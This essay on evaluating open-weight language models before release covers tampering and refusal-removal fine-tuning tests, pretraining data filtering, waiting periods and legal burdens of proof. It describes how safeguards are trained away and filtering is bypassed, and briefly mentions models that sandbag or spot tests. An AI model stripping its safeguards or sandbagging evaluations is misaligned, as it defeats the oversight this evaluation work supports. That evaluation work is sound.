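Evaluators usually test a model by sending it prompts and grading the replies. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this sets only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Testers can't try every prompt, since there are more possible prompts of just 20 tokens (word fragments) than particles in the known universe. And people who have the weights can change much more than the prompt. A model that refuses every dangerous request in testing may therefore still be able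 to give dangerous answers.

To measure how much testing with prompts alone misses, Che and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and applied eight methods meant to make it "unlearn" biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved several versions as they applied the methods and added one from earlier work, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt and six kinds of tampering, which alter either the weights or the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. They then used a multiple-choice biology test, on which guessing scores 25%, to measure how much of the knowledge came back.

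The original model scored 70%. The most successful unlearning method cut this to 26%, and the best prompt attack raised it only to 28%. The best tampering attack brought the score back to 66%, so an evaluator who tested only prompt attacks would have wrongly reported that the knowledge was gone.

Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute also supplied prompt attacks that it kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. One unlearning method resisted the attacks, with the model scoring 36% after the best one, but the method had badly damaged the model's ability to write fluent text.

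All 65 models were derived from the same small model, so the figures may not hold for larger ones. The finding is still a concern for developers who publish weights after testing only with prompts. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open models, included no tampering.

### The steps of the test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public account of an adversarial fine-tuning test. The OpenAI team tested gpt-oss-120b.

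1. Choose the harm. OpenAI tracked severe risks in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The team tested the first two, because it judged the model too far from dangerous self-improvement for some extra training to matter.
2. Set the attacker's budget. The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar sum for computing. This attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch, which is why the published weights would be useful.
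3. Train away the refusals. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Here it rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability.
4. Train the dangerous skill. For biology, the model practised with a web browser, studied specialist datasets and looked for errors that another OpenAI model had planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.
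5. Measure the result on tasks the model hasn't trained on. The team held back the professional-level hacking puzzles and also used five simulated computer networks. In biology it used four tests of its own and four run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.
6. Compare it with other models and with people. Open models show what anyone can already download. The closed baseline was OpenAI's o3, and in biology the team used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model. For some of the biology tests, it also had scores from human experts.

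Step 4 is easy to leave out. Testing a model after removing only its refusals measures the capabilities it already has, but a well-funded attacker could also train new ones into it.

### What OpenAI found

One of the biology tests required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The release version scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, the model scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. A regulator who saw only the first score could not have judged the model's knowledge of the subject.

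The fine-tuned model, however, fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how and lower on the other three in-house tests.

The comparison with open models was closer. The fine-tuned model roughly equalled Kimi K2 on practical know-how, slightly beat DeepSeek's R1-0528 on protocols, and did about as well as all three open models on the threat questions. It clearly beat them at troubleshooting experiments. On SecureBio's tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the DeepSeek model with a browser.

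Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. The gain on the professional puzzles was within the margin of error, and every model scored zero in the simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints. The original model had not refused these tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove. Most failures were general, such as mismanaging time or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but the owner of a live system would probably notice them.

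OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) used these results to support claims about total and added risk. For total risk, an internal advisory group judged that the fine-tuned model stayed below OpenAI's "High" capability level. For added risk, the company relied on the comparison with other open models.

That comparison covered only biology. The hacking study did not include open models as baselines, so its results support the claim that the model was weak at hacking, but not claims about how it compared with other open models.

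OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b but not the rival models it was compared with. This makes gpt-oss-120b look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was, so the small added risk OpenAI found is, if anything, an overestimate. The tests could still underestimate total risk if a real attacker would have trained the model better than OpenAI did.

### The Inkling assessment

The tests behind Thinking Machines' decision to publish Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in July 2026 had three parts.

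The company's internal tests covered dangerous knowledge, the ability to apply it in realistic settings, and a broad range of other harmful requests. Because Inkling accepts images and audio, the company also paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes across 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open models.

Four outside organisations then got early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect when someone was testing it. Only FAR.AI was assigned to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to hacking, the areas where publication could do the most damage.

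The company trained "helpful-only" variants of both models, which comply with harmful requests, and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. The variants gave no help beyond what existing open models offered.

The sequence was sensible, but outsiders have little evidence for checking the conclusion. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports, for example, that Inkling scored 98.6% on a standard test of refusing harmful requests. It gives no scores for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed, which would be far more useful.

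| | gpt-oss-120b | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's computing budget | Seven figures in dollars | Not stated |
| Training described | Refusals removed, then practice in biology and hacking | Refusals removed |
| Baselines | o3, plus named open models and some expert scores in biology | Existing open models, not named for these tests |
| Pass mark | OpenAI's "High" level, defined in words | No material added risk |
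| Uncertainty | Margins of error and a list of limitations | Not stated |
| Outside involvement | SecureBio helped with four biology tests | Four organisations, one of them on weapons and hacking |

The gpt-oss study is the better example for a legal standard to follow, mainly because critics can see which parts of it to challenge. The conclusion about Inkling may be just as sound, but a regulator would have to take much of it on trust.

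### Removing knowledge instead of refusals

If trained refusals can be removed so easily, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text that excluded certain biology topics.

Their filter searched the training documents for terms such as "pathogen". The stricter version removed every document containing at least two listed terms, or 8% to 9% of the documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

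The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific documents about the missing subjects. The models withstood about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, at which point the experiment ended. That was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could resist. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly broke one of those safeguards, didn't restore the missing knowledge either.

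Ten thousand steps is still a modest obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get. The harmless research documents and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. It is unclear how much rarer that expertise would be, or how much of the material an attacker would need.

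An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and preceded each with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to find them in a text. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics and largely prevented the models from using the abstracts. But every safeguard failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

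Some argue that someone who can find the right document could simply read it, so the model might add little. This argument is more convincing for experts than for novices, who might need the model to explain the document and apply it to their own failed experiment.

Later work improves on filtering, though in small models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous material. They filtered it out and also repeatedly trained their model to predict it badly. At one billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to reach the level of an unfiltered model as when the material was only filtered out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion weights,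 compared with Inkling's 975 billion.

The same paper describes a less encouraging case. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers fine-tuned it on such genomes and improved some of the abilities that the omission was meant to limit.

Light filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss-120b's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b and from o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without that halving, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. A developer that cites its filtering should therefore have to show that the knowledge is missing from the model.

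Filtering also suits some harms better than others. Thinking Machines suspects that dangerous biology depends heavily on specific findings in a limited set of documents, but that a capable model might work out some of what its developer removed. Filtering is less suited to hacking, because the same skills help people write and repair ordinary software. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty with dual-use information but considers filtering safer than relying on safeguards added later. It suggests giving the public a filtered model and reserving the full one for trusted users. A developer could adapt this by publishing the filtered weights and keeping the full model on its servers.

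### How the results can mislead

Tests use tasks that stand in for the harm, and those tasks can be poor substitutes. On the multiple-choice biology test that both Che and O'Brien used, someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. OpenAI's troubleshooting test focused more on laboratory practice, with questions written by scientists about protocols they had used themselves and that were unavailable online.

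Even good questions test only parts of a plan. A model that can troubleshoot an experiment may still be unable to guide a novice through the whole process, and a model that fails one step may still be dangerous to someone who can do that step without help. The best remedy is probably a controlled trial where novices attempt harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. One group would use the fine-tuned model and the other only the internet. Such trials are slow and expensive, so a regulator might reserve them for models that come close to the limit on cheaper tests.

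Testers can also give up too early. An adversarial fine-tuning test is more reliable than a set of prompts, but it still gives only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks. Tse and colleagues say simulated tampering provides a tighter upper bound, which is true only if nobody else can do better than the testers. OpenAI's team listed several ways someone might do better than it had. Its hacking data contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, its tools were simple, and it hadn't tried putting the filtered biology documents back.

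Testing at several fine-tuning budgets would help show whether a model's score is still rising. Suppose that $10,000 of fine-tuning brings a model to 40% on some test, $100,000 brings it to 46% and $1 million to 52%. The model passes if the limit is 55%, but each tenfold increase in spending has added six points, so an attacker with $10 million might reach 58%. The same final score would be much more reassuring if the three results had been 51%, 52% and 52%. The trend also helps in estimating what later attackers could do, because falling computing costs and better methods will eventually make today's $10 million attack affordable for people with much less money. A pass mark needs some margin to allow for these stronger attacks.

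Another partial remedy is to let a separate team attack the model with methods the developer hasn't seen. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a shared toolkit for tampering attacks. If every developer used it, their results would be easier to compare. But developers might then train their models to resist only the attacks in the toolkit, so a regulator would want to keep some attacks secret, as the AI Security Institute did.

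Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly when it detects a test, would look safer than it is, and an attacker might later gain access to its full ability.

Fine-tuning addresses this better than more prompts do, because training rewards the model for succeeding. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which a little fine-tuning brought out hidden abilities. A big jump in a few steps, as in Che's experiments, suggests that the ability was already there, while slow gains over thousands of steps suggest that the model is learning something new. Fine-tuning works less well when testers can't recognise a good answer, because they have nothing reliable to reward.

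Loopholes can also make a model look more skilled than it is. A model might find the solution to a hacking puzzle online, for example, so OpenAI's team blocked websites that contained solutions. The team saw no cheating through the browser. Evaluators should read a sample of the model's work as well as its scores, because they can't detect overestimates or underestimates from scores alone.

The last difficulty is that developers judge their own models. OpenAI defined "High" capability, ran most of the tests and had its own staff decide whether the model fell below that threshold. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats, which leaves a good deal to judgement. Thinking Machines also used its own criterion. This is a problem even if both companies acted in good faith, because both wanted to publish their models, and a borderline result is easier to excuse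 when the person interpreting it also sets the threshold. A regulator or standards body could set the threshold in advance and choose who runs the test.

### What a report should state

For an adversarial fine-tuning test to count as legal evidence, someone who distrusts the developer must be able to tell what the developer tested and what would have counted as failure. The report should cover at least six matters:

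- The attacker's budget. This includes computing, staff time, skill, data and tools, because $1 million of computing in amateur hands may achieve less than $50,000 in expert ones. The report should list each attack and give results at more than one level of spending. A seven-figure test would be a heavy burden for a university or small company, so the required budget should depend on how capable the model is. For a filtered model, the attacks should include putting the missing documents back, both through training and in the prompt.
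- The baseline. The report should name the other models, their versions and the date of the comparison, and state whether the testers fine-tuned them too. Baselines can change during a test. Two of OpenAI's open rivals came out too late for SecureBio's analysis. Since people dispute which baseline is right, the law should choose one and require the raw scores as well.
- The pass mark. The developer should file it with the regulator before testing starts, along with the tests it will use, so it can't run twenty and report the best five. "No material added risk" is too vague. A usable mark would specify a score on a named test, or a maximum lead over named models, and what happens if the tests disagree.
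- The uncertainty. OpenAI's troubleshooting test compared models and experts on 52 questions. A model that gets half of them right has a margin of error of almost 14 percentage points, so its true score on questions of that kind could be about 64%. If the limit is 60%, it shouldn't pass. The same score on 500 questions would have a margin of about 4 points and could pass. For claims about added risk, the developer should have to show that any lead over existing models is smaller than an agreed amount. If it only had to report that it found no significant difference, a small and noisy test would be the easiest to pass.
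- Independence. The report should state who chose the testers, who paid them, whether they had the weights and whether the developer could edit their findings. Tse and colleagues argue that audits of open models require full access to the weights and internal states. Prompts sent to a version with its refusals intact aren't a substitute. Wallace and colleagues published only a general description of their methods, to avoid helping attackers, so the regulator may need a confidential version with the details.
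- The model tested, and the changes that would require a new test. OpenAI's team used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and judged its final abilities to be similar. That may be reasonable, but a law should require a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, so that the regulator can see whether the published file is the same.

Tse and colleagues propose that developers retest the affected parts of a system after any material change in training data, later training methods, architecture, tools and agent abilities, or the form of release. A new generation of a model clearly counts as such a change. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the new model scored 31 on the firm's general capability index, 18 points above Inkling-Small, and 25% on one coding test, up from 5%. The first generation's safety results are therefore poor evidence about the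 second.

Thinking Machines arranged new outside tests for Inkling 2 Small. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that the model would be available through Tinker first, and that the weights would follow the next week once external safety testing was complete. Announcing a release date before the results are in puts some pressure on everyone involved to find no problems, which is another reason to file the pass mark first.

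Moving a model from API access to open weights requires a new test even if the weights haven't changed, because tests of the hosted version may have included its filters and account controls.

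## What waiting time proves

A law could instead let a developer publish a model's weights a fixed period, such as six months, after hosted access begins. The wait alone would prove nothing about the model, though anyone could check the date, and developers couldn't skew it as they can skew test results.

An observation is evidence of danger only if it is more likely when the model is dangerous than when it is safe. Six months will pass in both cases, so the wait itself does not change the odds that the model is dangerous. If a developer finished a model, locked away the only copy and took it out six months later, nobody would know any more about it than before.

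Publishing the model might still do less harm than it would have done on the first day, because the world outside the safe has moved on. Other developers may have published something just as capable. If the developer had let people use the model in the meantime, they could also have tested it, or used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. A regulator can measure each of these:

| What can happen during the wait | How to measure it | What could mislead |
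|---|---|---|
| Defenders find weaknesses | Distinct, confirmed, serious flaws reported to someone who can fix them | Raw counts full of duplicates and false alarms |
| Defenders repair them | How many attacks that worked at the start still work at the end | Fixes that users haven't installed |
| Evaluators run better tests | Tests completed, with results | Days of access counted as days of testing |
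| Rivals publish comparable weights | The model's lead over the best downloadable one on release day | An average lag from earlier models |

Only the last of these can happen while the model is in storage, because the others depend on who has access to it and what they do.

### Nine months with GPT-2

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and published it in four sizes over nine months, during which, as Solaiman recounts, it did research both internally and with outside partners. The smallest version had 124 million weights and the largest 1.5 billion. OpenAI was worried about fake news, spam and phishing, so it watched for signs of misuse between releases while its partners studied how convincing and how adaptable the model was. It reported the results when it published the largest version in November:

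- Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of ten. The largest version scored 6.91, the next one down 6.72 and the one below that 6.07.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist material and concluded that extremist groups could misuse it.
- OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on without other methods.
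- OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The Cornell scores are the most useful for a release decision. The last increase in size added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the one before it. If the second-largest version had caused no visible trouble since August, the largest probably wouldn't cause much either, at least through more convincing prose. OpenAI could reason this way because it had published a series of gradually stronger models. A developer that hosts one model for nine months and then publishes it has no such series.

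The extremism study weighed against release, but OpenAI published the model anyway. Withholding it was also achieving less by then, because two recent Brown University graduates had released a replica of the full-size version in August. So in nine months, evaluators had completed several studies, defenders had gained an imperfect detector, and a replica had become public. A regulator could have assessed these developments without knowing how long they took.

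### Twelve days with Stable Diffusion

A waiting period lasts only as long as the weights stay private. The leak of Stable Diffusion's weights ended Stability AI's hosted-only stage after twelve days. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so twelve days was too short for much of it.

The leak may have done little extra harm, since Stability AI published the weights itself later that month. It would have mattered far more if the company had planned to wait six months. If there is a 2% chance each month that somebody leaks or steals the weights, a six-month wait has about an 11% chance of ending early, and a twelve-month wait about 22%. The 2% is invented, but the risk builds up the longer the wait, and it probably grows with the number of people who hold copies.

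A developer should therefore do the most important work first. If it schedules its adversarial fine-tuning test for month five and the weights leak in month two, the public gets a model that nobody has tested in the form attackers will use.

### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Subscribers to its coding service could use the model that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Z.ai normally publishes quickly, but it held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and differs only in the later stages of training. As Z.ai increased that training, the hacking ability grew "faster than we expected", according to the model card, *GLM-5.3*.

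The card gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 (shorter / longer time limit) | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 36 / 70 | 181 / 247 | 216 / 293 |

noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains that CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a known bug, not whether it can discover a new one. ExploitBench uses 41 bugs in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, and scores how far a model gets from crashing the program towards controlling it. ExploitGym also tests whether a model can turn flaws into attacks. GLM-5.3 made its big gains on these last two, where it more than doubled its predecessor's scores but stayed well behind the best closed models.

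Z.ai disclosed much less about the review than about the benchmarks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and said it would use the two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. It also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after publication. The model card has long footnotes on how Z.ai ran each benchmark but doesn't mention the review, so it gives no tests, results or pass mark for it. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

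Even the length of the wait is uncertain. Cornelißen dates the weights to 28 August, while a later article, noze's *GLM-5.3*, puts them at 25 August, three days ahead of Z.ai's deadline. The weights came with a new licence that requires hosting companies with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review by Z.ai before commercial use, but this does not stop a criminal with a private copy.

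The informative tests came later. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as noted by Fasano and colleagues. Their own study for Anthropic followed on 29 September and found the safeguards easy to get past. A month later, the security firm Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation on 30 October and found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

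The first of these four reports appeared 34 days after the hosted launch and the last 77 days after it. If Z.ai had waited those eleven weeks without giving these testers the weights, it might have published with no more outside evidence than it had in August, because outside testers may not start until they have the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, planned to test Kimi K3 only once Moonshot had published it.

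Short testing periods are common for closed models too. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects public statements about how long outside evaluators had before a launch. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked its work. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because developing the experiments would have taken too long. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such work, twice as many as in a two-week delay. But evaluators with 20 days of access can still spend only three of them testing, so a regulator would do better to count finished tests.

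### Do defenders repair things in time?

The best argument for delay is that it gives defenders time to fix weaknesses the model would help attackers exploit. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and limited access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. The company expected similar capabilities to spread soon, and Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes it calling the programme "an urgent attempt to put these capabilities to work for defensive purposes".

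Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. They consider that head start over, citing GLM-5.3. The head start lasted 143 days, measured from the April announcement to 28 August.

Once a flaw is found, however, the people who maintain the software still have to fix it. As an invented example, suppose maintainers receive reports of 5,000 flaws and fix 200 of them in seven months. At that pace, the remaining 4,800 would take another fourteen years.

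A regulator shouldn't take a projection like that literally, because some reports will be duplicates or trivial, and maintainers may fix the worst flaws first. On the other hand, a fix protects only the users who install it.

The bottleneck is human labour. In one bug search that noze describes, an AI system produced 759 crashes, and manual checking reduced them to nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws, or about 84 crashes per flaw. A model that finds flaws faster can simply lengthen the queue for manual checking.

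Z.ai's public ledger of flaws shows how short two weeks is for this purpose. On 18 August it listed 2,436 findings across 269 projects. Of these, 53 were public and 2,383 were under embargo, with their details kept secret, normally to give maintainers time to fix them. Some embargoed flaws may already have had fixes, but ten days later anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for the rest. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) notes that 14 days is also the longest embargo allowed on a well-known group of security mailing lists. That limit may be reasonable for a single flaw whose fix is nearly ready, but not for two thousand flaws at once.

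Counting fixes is a poor measure because it leaves out flaws nobody has reported. A more direct test would be to run the model, without its safeguards, against the same set of widely used programs at the start and end of the wait. If it can break into 200 of them in March and 180 of the updated versions in September, defenders have secured a tenth of the vulnerable programs. But if only 60% of users have installed the updates, the number of vulnerable installations has fallen by only about 6%.

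A slow repair rate can support opposite conclusions. Supporters of delay can argue that defenders need longer. Supporters of release can answer that more months won't help maintainers who are already overwhelmed, and that a closed programme for a few large companies leaves out many people who could be repairing their own software. Both arguments are reasonable, and which is stronger depends on why repairs are slow. If the cause is a shortage of skilled people, paying for more of them would help more than extending the wait.

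Some sceptics doubt that defenders needed the head start. According to Epoch AI, they argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but GPT-5.5 was a hosted model whose users OpenAI could still monitor and ban.

### Waiting for rivals to catch up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this gap at four to seven months by matching each open model to the earlier closed model that performed about as well.

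The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded non-expert could do to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these simulations as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker because it used fewer simulations. CAISI reached a similar figure for general ability, judging GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

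Suppose the developer of a leading closed model waits seven months before publishing its weights. On these figures, people could probably already download a model about as good at hacking by then, so the release would add little risk. This is the most predictable benefit of waiting, but it has several limits.

The estimate describes the past, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Over a six-month wait, capability would grow by a factor of about 1.7 at the first rate and 2.4 at the second. A waiting period set by statute could therefore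 be badly out of date within a year.

Overall scores can also hide the most important difference between models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, ahead of GLM-5.2. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 did not reach the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20 tasks. A developer that cited K3 as a comparable open model would therefore be wrong about this ability, even though K3 is comparable in some others.

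The lag is even less useful for a model that is already the best open one. GLM-5.3 was 22 points ahead of Kimi K3 on ExploitBench when Z.ai published it. The added risk depended on how soon another open model would close that gap, but AISI's figure measures the distance between open models and closed ones.

A waiting rule can also fail to make a release less consequential if rivals have to wait too. Suppose one developer finishes a model in January and a rival finishes an equally good one in March. Without a rule, the first model is the only one of its kind for two months. If both developers must wait six months, they publish in July and September, and the first model is still alone for two months, though the delay may help defenders. Rivals catch up during the wait only if they are exempt from the rule or outside its reach. Even then, the total risk hasn't fallen, because a rival has already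 raised it, which is the baseline problem again.

### What a fixed period can still do

A minimum wait has practical advantages even though it isn't evidence. It gives maintainers a deadline and stops a developer from introducing a model and publishing the weights ten days later, before outsiders have examined it properly. It also takes few resources to enforce. A small developer might find a few months' delay easier to bear than a seven-figure test, though users and researchers would also have to wait.

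What a waiting period proves depends largely on when it starts. If it starts with public hosted access, it can pass without anyone testing the weights or telling maintainers about a flaw. If it starts when independent testers receive the weights and defenders get access to the model, the same number of months gives them a chance to run tests and report flaws to maintainers. The developer would still have to report what the testers and defenders found.

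## Who must prove the case, and how strongly

Suppose a developer has hosted a model for six months without a serious incident, and outside testers have trained away its safeguards and found nothing alarming. This evidence is reassuring but not conclusive. Whether the developer may now publish the weights could depend less on the evidence than on who must legally prove their case, and how strongly.

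### Two burdens and several standards

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two parts. The burden of production is the duty to put forward evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence leaves the decision-maker unconvinced. One party often carries both, but a law can separate them. For example, a law could require the developer to run the tests and hand over the results, but allow the developer to release the weights unless the government persuades a court that the model is dangerous.

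US courts use several standards of proof. The percentages below are rough, because courts rarely put numbers on any standard except the ordinary civil one.

| Standard | Typical use | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop | Well below 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil lawsuits | Just over 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital | Perhaps 75% |
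| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal convictions | 90% or more |

"Substantial evidence" doesn't fit into this table because it has more than one meaning. A court that reviews an agency's decision for substantial evidence usually asks whether a reasonable person could have reached the same conclusion from the record. In drug law, the phrase describes the kind of study a manufacturer must provide. A statute on model weights that used the phrase without defining it could lead to years of litigation over which meaning applies.

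### How drug law treats missing evidence

Nobody may sell a new drug across state lines in the United States without an approved application. The application must contain full reports of the investigations into the drug's safety, according to the statute's text on GovInfo. Under the federal regulations on eCFR, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse approval if tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. Gaps in the evidence therefore count against the manufacturer, which carries both burdens.

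The manufacturer must also provide substantial evidence that the drug works. OpenJurist's *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson* reproduces the statutory definition, which requires adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The definition specifies the quality of the studies and who must be able to rely on them, but sets no probability. This approach would be practical for model tests too.

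Releasing model weights differs from approving a drug in several ways. The FDA judges whether a drug is safe under the conditions on its proposed label, whereas the main worry about open weights is uses that no developer would recommend. Drug companies can also test an experimental drug on volunteers in a controlled trial. A model developer cannot give its model to real terrorists and compare them with a control group, so it might be unable to produce evidence as direct as a drug company's, however much it spent.

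The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval if new evidence turns up, as a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw describes. Withdrawal cuts off most of the supply because pills already sold can't be copied the way released weights can. This difference is a reason to demand more evidence for weights than for drugs, even though evidence for weights is harder to get. A university that gives its weights away also can't recover the cost of gathering evidence through patent-protected sales, as a drug company can with the cost of trials.

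### How chemicals law treated it

For forty years, US chemicals law worked nearly the other way round. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally had to establish that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. The main weaknesses that Congress's audit office identified in 2013 were the EPA's limited power to make companies test their chemicals and the requirement that it choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling a risk (Bergeson and Engler, 2026, *TSCA Chemical Safety*).

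One of the main ways the EPA could order tests was to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, which was hard to do without tests. Companies had little reason to look for problems themselves, because doing so could only strengthen the government's case.

Asbestos became the best-known example. The EPA spent a decade preparing a ban and issued it in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw it out in 1991 in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. Mondaq's *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* reports that the court agreed asbestos was hazardous but found that the agency hadn't adequately considered milder measures, such as labels or partial bans. Rothschild (2024) writes that the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical already on the market under the old law. People disagreed for decades about why the rule had failed, and some agency staff and environmental groups blamed the cost-benefit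 analysis that the statute required.

The EPA had more success with PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. It banned them in 1979 under a section of the Act specific to PCBs, in which Congress had already settled much of what the agency would otherwise have had to prove.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016 after "persistent concerns" about the EPA's slow pace (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2024). The revised Act requires the agency to evaluate high-priority chemicals and, McLean (2025) notes, to make an affirmative finding about the risk of each new one. It also dropped the least-burdensome requirement. In *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, Toxic-Free Future credits the reforms with restrictions on two solvents, trichloroethylene and methylene chloride, but calls progress slow.

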